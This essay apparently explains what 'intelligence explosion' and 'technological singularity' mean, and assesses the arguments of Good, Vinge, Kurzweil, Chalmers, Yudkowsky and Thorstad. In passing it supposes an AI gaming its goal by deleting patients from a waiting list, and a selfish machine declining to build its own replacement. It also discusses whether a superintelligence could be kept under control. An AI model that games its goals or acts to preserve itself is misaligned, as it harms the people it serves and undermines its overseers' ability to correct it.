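# The Intelligence Explosion and the Technological Singularity: What the Terms Mean, and Whether Humans Would Merge with Machines or Stagnate Under a Benevolent AI

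## What "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, faster and faster, until machines far surpass people. The technological singularity is a point or period at which people can no longer control or predict technological change, usually because such machines are driving it. The two terms have separate histories, and a person can consistently expect one and doubt the other, although many writers treat them as synonyms.

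The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the word "explosion" in the late 1950s, and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized "technological singularity" in the early 1980s. For a long time both terms belonged mainly to science fiction, futurism and a small circle of researchers. By 2026 company executives and economists were also using them, but with different meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, while some economists reserved "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical limit that no physical machine could reach. A headline that uses either term is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker explains which meaning applies.

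### Superintelligence, self-improvement and alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. By this definition, a program that can only play chess is not a superintelligence, even if it beats every grandmaster.

Bostrom's wording leaves open how the machine exceeds people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished two ways. A mind might think as people do but much faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", or it might think better in a way that more speed alone could never achieve. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, in which a thousand years of thought would probably not add up to one human insight. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the fast kind.

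Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which is in turn better at building AI. Suppose a software team needs twelve months to write a coding assistant. The assistant then does some of the routine work, so the team finishes the next version in ten months, and that version helps them finish another in eight. But if each new version is much harder to write than the last, the next one may take fourteen months even with better tools. An intelligence explosion depends on the help from AI growing faster than the difficulty, a condition that economists can write as an equation.

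People still do most of the work in that example, and writers disagree about whether it should count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes quite different uses of the term. Some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Still others apply it when improvement accelerates, whether or not people remain involved.

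Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, drew the line differently. They adopted a scale on which "weak" self-improvement raises a system's performance within a fixed method, and "strong" self-improvement raises its ability to improve. Their example of the weak kind is neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network and keeps the best. The networks get better, but the search method stays the same. Whether a case qualifies as strong can depend on where one draws the boundary of the "system". The coding assistant never edits itself, so the software alone hardly qualifies, but the team and its software together do become better at improving. This wider boundary allows the human share of the work to be large, small or nil. It seems more useful for judging how fast AI will advance, because a laboratory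 that has automated half its work can speed up too.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value. A very capable system can still be misaligned. For example, if a hospital asked it to shorten a waiting list, it might simply delete patients' names. People's intentions and values can also conflict, since people sometimes ask for things that are bad for them. An AI that does what its owner asks could behave very differently from one that does what is good for everyone, yet either could reasonably be called "aligned".

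### How the terms arose

The earliest known mention of a singularity in technological progress is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend of 25 years, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero.

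The sentence about a singularity is Ulam's paraphrase, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, in a passage about where civilisation was heading, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on a different worry, that humanity's interests might shift and "the present curiosities in science may cease". People who cite von Neumann as the first person to predict superintelligence are reading a good deal into the remark.

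In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that engineers had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. They could then use it to design a better one. At that point, Good said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Decades later, researchers named this the alignment problem.

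Good (1965) gave the famous version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in the wording Vinge later reproduced.

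People often leave out that proviso when they quote Good. The website organism.earth, which collects his sayings, ends the sentence at "need ever make". The shorter version sounds like a promise, but Good's claim was conditional, and what life would be like after an intelligence explosion depends on whether the condition is met.

Vinge joined the two ideas. He recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* gives the piece as its earliest citation for *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point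 that nobody could see past, just as an observer cannot see into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for novelists, who now needed a nuclear war to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible in a story set more than a century ahead.

Vinge knew of Ulam's sentence but thought it fell short of his own idea. In 2001 he said that von Neumann had expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge's fundamental reason was more specific. He thought technology would create something smarter than humans, and that humans would then no longer be the source of the creative impetus.

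Vinge's 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, is the fullest statement of the idea. It defines the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge listed four ways of reaching it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Because three of these depended on better hardware, and hardware had improved very steadily for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

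The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a mass readership and changed its meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". His account includes superhuman machines but centers on the merger of human thinking with technology. He also cited the line from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying", which led many later readers to take Ulam's paraphrase for a quotation.

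For two decades, Kurzweil has kept the same dates for two predictions, both of which Galeon and Reedy (2017) quoted in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*. He predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a valid Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it and with a person cannot tell them apart, and so reach human levels of intelligence. He put the singularity in 2045, when he said people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again put it at around 2045, this time referring to "millions of times" the computing power that biology provides.

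The 2045 date is less firm than it looks. Kurzweil tied it to the year when the world's new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but the research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, could not see why a singularity should happen at that multiple. The date might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should happen, though the changes Kurzweil forecast for the early 2030s already sound disruptive enough. His 2029 date is easier to test because it is tied to an event that an observer could check.

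Earlier forecasts did poorly. In 1958, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988. In 1965, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. The period Vinge predicted has not yet ended. These results are only weak evidence about whether Good's reasoning was sound, because he could have been right about the mechanism but wrong by decades about its timing.

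### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" covered several theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay for its blog. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
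| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

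The loop in the bottom row does not need AI. Yudkowsky thought that people with computer links in their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of those links.

The three core claims support one another, and someone can hold all of them, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, Kurzweil's 2005 book forecasts that by the end of the century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. This forecast extends today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Under the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can make such a forecast, because they would have to predict what minds superior to their own would do.

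The smooth curve also fits poorly with the strong explosion claim. Past curves show how fast humans invent things. If machines take over the inventing, the work will proceed at the speed of electronics, and there is no particular reason to expect the old slope to hold. Kurzweil himself estimated that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits, which makes it harder to see why his exponential trends would continue unchanged once circuits do the research.

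The idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails is also in tension with the idea of an intelligence explosion. The claim that smarter minds will keep building smarter minds, up to the limits of physics, is a prediction about what smarter minds will do. If their behavior were completely unpredictable, they might just as easily stop after one round.

Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability looks the weakest. Yudkowsky illustrated it by pointing out that you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move. But a beginner who can't foresee a single move can still safely bet that Deep Blue will beat another beginner, because the beginner knows it is trying to win. How far people could see past the singularity therefore depends partly on alignment. If they knew what a superintelligence wanted, they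 could predict a fair amount about the world it would make. Otherwise, they would be much closer to Vinge's black hole.

Vinge's essay draws on all three schools. He used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive, quoted Good on the runaway that would follow, and described what would come after only by analogy. He avoids the contradiction because he doesn't extend the hardware trend past the horizon. Kurzweil avoids it differently. He wrote in 2005 that the singularity will look like a break in history to "unenhanced biological humanity", and argued in 2024 that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. On this view, the horizon recedes as the observer gets smarter, but whether it does so for any actual person depends on whether merging with machines works.

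Yudkowsky disliked seeing the schools "mashed up into Singularity paste". He also criticized an old guide by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He objected that nothing follows from this definition and that it gives nobody a reason to care about the date. He credited Vinge with coining the word. Vinge did coin "technological singularity" as the name of the event-horizon thesis, but "singularity" itself had appeared in print in 1958.

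### Mechanism, process and end state

Despite such efforts, writers still conflated the terms. Yudkowsky himself wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Salamon and colleagues, and its abstract presents "technological singularity" as the name that later authors gave to Good's intelligence explosion.

A clearer distinction between the terms has since become standard. As Zhang and colleagues put it, recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and the singularity is the hypothesised end state. In the earlier example, the mechanism is a tool helping to write its successor, the process is a run of ever shorter rounds, and the end state is a world that its human inhabitants can no longer steer or foresee.

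This arrangement is useful mainly because it shows where the chain can break. The mechanism can run without producing an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues faulted Good on this point, arguing that a machine that designs better machines need not set off a runaway if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as computing power, limits progress. The end state might also come about another way, since two of Vinge's four routes go through human brains. The chain is a hypothesis, and it would be a mistake to treat evidence for its first link as evidence for its last.

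"Intelligence explosion" has a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, which is the common one in 2026, recursive self-improvement makes AI capabilities rise so fast that years of progress happen in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues used the strict sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call such a curve a finite-time singularity. It is much steeper than exponential growth, because a quantity that doubles every month is still finite on any given date.

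No real machine could satisfy the strict definition, given limits on energy, matter and the speed of light. The definition describes the shape of a curve in a model, and it is useful to economists because it distinguishes one family of equations from another. Even enthusiasts do not claim that a real singularity would meet it. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to run into physical limits. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would "still be finite", and in 2024 he called the singularity a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift.

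Suppose that AI systems made five years' worth of progress in six months, and that a chip shortage then brought the pace back to normal. Most people would call this an intelligence explosion. An economist using the strict definition would not, though both would have the facts right. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for an intermediate case, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training hardware. This is much closer to what people usually argue about, and a company could try to measure it.

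### Trying the definitions on three cases

Hypothetical cases help show how much the definitions differ. In the first, an intelligence explosion is fast, but people can still follow it. AI systems at a few laboratories make as much progress in one year as the whole field made in the previous six. Each generation writes a clear account of how its successor works, outside inspectors check the accounts, and governments twice halt the process for a month so that everyone can catch up. By the end of the year, the systems are better than people at nearly everything and still stop when told to.

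This is an intelligence explosion in the loose sense but not the strict one. It is hard to call it a singularity, if that means change beyond human control or prediction. People had to replace many of their old models, but they could see what was replacing them. Good hoped for something like this. In his 1958 lecture, he feared that the transition would be very short, because no artificial brain would be much use until it was near a critical size. He favoured early work on simulating intelligence partly because it would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt". Inspectors might not be able to keep up with systems improving at that speed, but the definitions allow for the possibility that they could.

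Suppose the world changes radically without superintelligence. Over twenty years, engineers make energy almost free, doctors cure most diseases and double the human lifespan, and factories make nearly any object from cheap raw materials. Computers help, but none is more intelligent overall than a talented person. This could well be a singularity by the wording of Kurzweil's 2005 definition, since change is fast and deep and human life will not go back to what it was. It also fits Ulam's report of von Neumann's remarks. Vinge would have disagreed, because he considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described a similar world as a sign that no singularity was coming, with very powerful hardware that never wakes up and a golden age that is also an end of progress. The scenario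 is not an intelligence explosion in any sense, because it has no loop of improving intelligence.

Finally, suppose superintelligence arrives slowly. AI improves a little each year for eighty years while schools, courts and parliaments adjust, and by the end machines greatly exceed people in virtually every domain. There has been recursive self-improvement, since each generation helped to build the next, but no explosion. This does not fit Vinge's picture of a singularity, because he expected the transition to be quick, perhaps the blink of an eye. The slower pace also gives people more time to prepare and correct mistakes, which could matter enormously for how things turn out. But Vinge's reason for expecting a singularity still applies in full. People at the end share their world with minds they cannot outthink, and they may be no better able to predict or overrule those minds than if the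 machines had appeared in a week.

Writers who expect people to survive the arrival of superintelligence have mostly imagined two ways of living with it. In one, people raise their own abilities by merging with technology, through implants, close links to computers or copies of their minds, so that some of the superintelligences are former humans. This is Kurzweil's singularity, and Vinge thought combining humans and computers was probably an easier path to superintelligence than pure AI. In the other, the machines remain separate and run the world on people's behalf. Good outlined an early version, in which machines aim to serve human beings and nobody needs to work. Vinge imagined servants so capable that people would inhabit a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods". People there might be safe and comfortable but stop developing, or stop deciding anything important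 about their own future. The two futures could overlap, since Vinge added that he might wish to become one of the gods himself. Whether a benevolent AI would grant that wish, and what would happen to people who never made it, depends on what the AI values and how much say people keep.

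## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

The passage that people usually quote from Good's 1965 paper is three sentences long, and later writers for and against an intelligence explosion nearly all start from it. Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
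3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The proviso that the machine be docile applies only to step 5. If steps 1 to 4 are sound, the explosion happens whether the machine is docile or not. People would also need the machine's cooperation before they could control it, since they would learn how to control it by asking it. Good mentioned only the first machine, but he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he would not try to guess, so every later machine would have to be docile too. Vinge doubted that even the first could be. In his view, such a machine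 would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

### What "unquestionably" hides

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Good compared the machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time, but large teams with specialised tools design computers. A machine that outdid every individual engineer might still do worse than the industry as a whole. Running thousands of copies might close that gap, but that is an extra assumption.

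Good's argument also moves from the claim that machines could design better machines to the claim that they would. He had noticed this problem himself in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

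An explosion also requires each new machine to design a better one, without the improvements dwindling. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the improvements can continue forever without the total passing a fixed limit. The five steps also include no time limit. A machine that needed a century to design its successor would satisfy all of them up to the word "explosion".

Good's 1962 essay is more careful. He imagined engineers first matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to match a human baby's. Spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. There would then, again "unquestionably", be an explosive development in science, which a note defines as one far faster than has ever occurred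 in any science. This claim about the pace of discovery could be true even if machine intelligence levelled off. Good thought that if machines had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred human geniuses, but he considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill in the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

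1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these long periods to make the premises easier to accept, but they also make the conclusion compatible with quite a slow rise in intelligence.

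Chalmers offered two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The evolutionary argument is the weaker one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may have evolved only by an extraordinary fluke, and that our existence doesn't rule this out, because nobody would be there to notice on a planet where it failed to evolve. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his later reply to critics.

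Premise 2 depends on an extendible method, Chalmers's term for a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain still simulates an average brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, because engineers who have trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers saw no reason why progress should stop at exactly the human level.

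Chalmers supported premise 3 with an explicit version of Good's loop. He called the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and used δ for the gap in intelligence between them. If each system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough generations will produce AI++. This works only if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Good had assumed this thesis without argument in 1965 when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the serious dispute since 2010 concerns it.

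Chalmers described three classes of obstacle that could make the argument fail. Structural obstacles would prevent the loop from amplifying any ability. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or find that the gains shrink with each generation. Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to an ability that people care little about. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which he divided into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational obstacles, such as a ban or an AI+ that does not want a successor. He thought motivational obstacles were the most likely of all these to prevent an explosion.

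### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The claim that intelligence will explode seems to assume that people, mice and machines can be placed on a single scale. Some researchers deny that such a scale exists even for humans. Chalmers conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument for an intelligence explosion works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

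He answered by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be some specific ability, such as programming, and let G′ be a system's ability to create systems with G. Suppose that people can build a system δ times as good at G as they are, where δ is now a ratio greater than one, and that every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. Then the nth generation can be at least δⁿ times as good at G as people are. With a gain of 10% per generation, it takes 49 generations to multiply the ability a hundredfold.

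The restated argument works, but it shows only that programming ability might explode, along with the abilities that depend on it. Chalmers found this link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and he thought that some measures of intelligence might correlate well with calculation but poorly with wisdom. Showing that machines would also become better at governing, for example, requires a further argument.

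Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, worried less about definitions. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many different fields without wasting computation. But he argued that the first people to wonder why fire is hot didn't need to define "fire", because they could point at the bright hot stuff coming off the sticks. He similarly pointed to whatever it is in brains that can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity. If a machine had enough of it to transform the physical world, he argued, it would not matter what anyone called it. That seems right for asking the question, though a forecaster measuring growth still has to choose something to count.

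### Whether better minds are better designers

Chalmers's main example in support of the proportionality thesis was Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the fullest critique of the argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to this example. He argued that plenty of people in Turing's day were cleverer than Turing but had nothing like his gift for designing intelligent machines, so the example concerns a talent for design, which is not the same as intelligence. It is also unclear why Turing's advantage in design should count as small, and his machines could not design anything, so they did not continue the chain. Most importantly, the example comes from the very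 beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot establish what happens after many rounds. These objections succeed against the example, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted. Chalmers had already said that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on that thesis.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised a similar doubt with Chalmers by parodying the argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better than other teachers' pupils, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any lesson can achieve. Chalmers thought the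 comparison was worth thinking about and that defenders of the original argument would have to show how designing AI is different.

One difference is that an AI designer can change the system that learns as well as what it learns. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote that a self-improving machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". The software engineer Ramez Naam had argued in 2010 that such a loop is less new than it sounds, since people already use each generation of technology to build the next. Yudkowsky's defence answers Naam's point fairly well. He argues that agriculture, science and computers all brought large gains, but that people, unlike an AI, could never use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking.

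A system that can rewrite itself is not necessarily good at it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI agents, distinguishes the system that people want to improve from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies the changes. If the improver stays the same, the result is only the weak kind of self-improvement, however many rounds it runs. To test the proportionality thesis, a laboratory would therefore have to measure whether each generation is better than the last at producing gains, because rising scores on ordinary tasks are not enough to show this.

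### Curves that flatten

Many things that grow explosively for a time later level off, following an S-shaped curve. The steep part of the curve alone does not show that this will happen. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and a 2019 United Nations projection has the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

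Thorstad gave several reasons to expect AI to follow the same pattern. One is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Another is physical limits, since the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

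Finding good ideas also gets harder over time. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the computer industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so it had to use far more labour and money. Thorstad stresses that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

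This is strong evidence against assuming that progress continues without increasing effort. Bostrom made roughly that assumption in the book *Superintelligence*. In his model, the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. He supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. Thorstad replied that effort had risen steeply, which suggests that recalcitrance had been rising too.

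But the chip industry kept its doublings going for decades because its research effort grew fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. AI that does research adds to that effort. Whether the extra effort grows faster than the problems get harder depends on numbers that neither Good nor Chalmers supplied. Thorstad acknowledges that several models favourable to an explosion already include diminishing research productivity.

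The S-curve is also less damaging than it first appears, because progress could level off far above human intelligence. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to them. He also expected cleverer systems to find new methods when old ones ran out, "leaping" to promising designs where a process of small steps would get stuck. Even if algorithms stopped improving early, greater speed could still put machines far ahead of people. Chalmers imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years.

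Thorstad also argues from the returns on computing power. A survey by Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The rescaling problem applies here too, at least to the two games. Elo ratings are built so that a fixed gap in rating means fixed odds of winning, so when a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against any given opponent grow exponentially. Whether progress looks slow therefore depends on whether one plots ratings or odds. This objection is harder to make for the weather and oil results.

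Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the thesis, in which machine intelligence sustains exponential or faster growth until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He asks for extraordinary evidence for that claim, and nobody has provided it. But a looser kind of intelligence explosion, with years of progress in months, could happen on the steep part of an S-curve and then stop. Thorstad himself set aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. His case is strong against expecting growth on the larger scale by default, but much weaker against a few years of very fast progress.

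### The return on thinking

Yudkowsky's paper is the fullest defence of Good's argument. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, whereas Yudkowsky treated the question as one of estimating a quantity he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much new thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its present ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. To explain why small differences in the return could matter greatly, he described the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in December 1942.

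In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to shut it down after 28 minutes. It was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the pile had reached the same k with its immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much it yields. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software has a much shorter delay than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

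Yudkowsky insisted that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. He used k to separate three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Each further gain requires exponentially more thought, a machine as clever as von Neumann finds that von Neumann himself has already made the easier discoveries, and life goes on much as before. In an "intelligence combustion", k is barely above one. AI gradually takes over the world's mental work and the economy speeds up, perhaps until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one with little delay, and one system can improve enormously before anybody builds new factories.

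Yudkowsky thought an explosion was more likely, partly because of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that equal gains in intelligence did not require exponentially growing effort. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is a different search process from engineering and was working below the human level. The evidence counts against the view that gains in intelligence must always become exponentially harder, but it is much weaker evidence about how easily engineers or machines could go further.

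Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is better, because it identifies something an AI could do that humans never could. But it does not establish how large the return would be, which he presented as an open problem. He acknowledged that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate between which two layers of uranium the pile would become critical, but nobody understood minds well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

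### Learning from one's own output

Language models can write unlimited text to train their successors, but Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explained in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* why this is not Good's loop of machines designing better machines. A successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output becomes a copy if it succeeds perfectly. Otherwise it will differ, but nothing in the process favours differences that are improvements. Over the generations, rare cases may drop out and errors may grow, which researchers call model collapse. If the same family of models also grades the results, scores may rise only because the models increasingly agree with themselves.

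A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, changes this. Suppose a model writes a thousand attempted proofs, the checker accepts thirty, and engineers train the next model on those thirty. The old model wrote all the training material, but the checker selected it and rejected wrong proofs, however persuasive. The next model can therefore learn to write valid proofs, which the old one did not do reliably. Software tests and laboratory experiments can provide the same kind of check. Absolute Zero, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues surveyed, sets itself reasoning tasks and verifies the answers by running code.

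The share of outside data need not stay large. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues analysed, each round of training mixes the old model's output with some outside data, and the original error shrinks by the outside share. If that share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, it approaches zero, yet the original error still vanishes in the long run. If the share falls much faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains for ever. Whether the error vanishes depends on the total correction over all the rounds.

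The objection therefore defeats a crude version of self-improvement, in which a machine only produces more text, but not Good's argument, which concerned a machine that designs better machines. Nor does it show that people must stay involved, because an AI that runs its own experiments can discover that it is wrong without human help. Zenil and colleagues themselves observed that leading developers, with models such as Fable and Astra, have moved beyond purely statistical language models. The objection does suggest that progress will be uneven, and self-improvement should go fastest where results are easy to check. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, and no comparable program can check whether a policy is wise.

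### What follows if the premises hold

Chalmers assumes that people can build a system somewhat better than themselves at building such systems, that each gain brings a proportionate gain in the next round, and that nothing stops the process. If all this is true, the ability to build such systems will tend to rise until it is far above the human level. This conclusion is substantial, but readers can easily read more into it than the assumptions support.

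The conclusion leaves open how quickly machines would improve. If each generation improved an ability by 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations. That would be 490 years if each generation lasted ten years, and about four years if each lasted a month. To argue that the later steps would be quick, Chalmers had to assume separately that AI+ systems run on hardware much faster than brains. The conclusion also leaves open how large the total improvement would be, because the proportionality thesis might hold for ten generations and fail at the eleventh.

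Good's argument does not imply that one machine would win. The loop of machines designing better machines could run inside a single system or through thousands of laboratories that learn from one another. Thorstad noted that a slower rise gives rivals more time to compete and people more time to react. Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. This was a guess about politics that his argument about design does not support.

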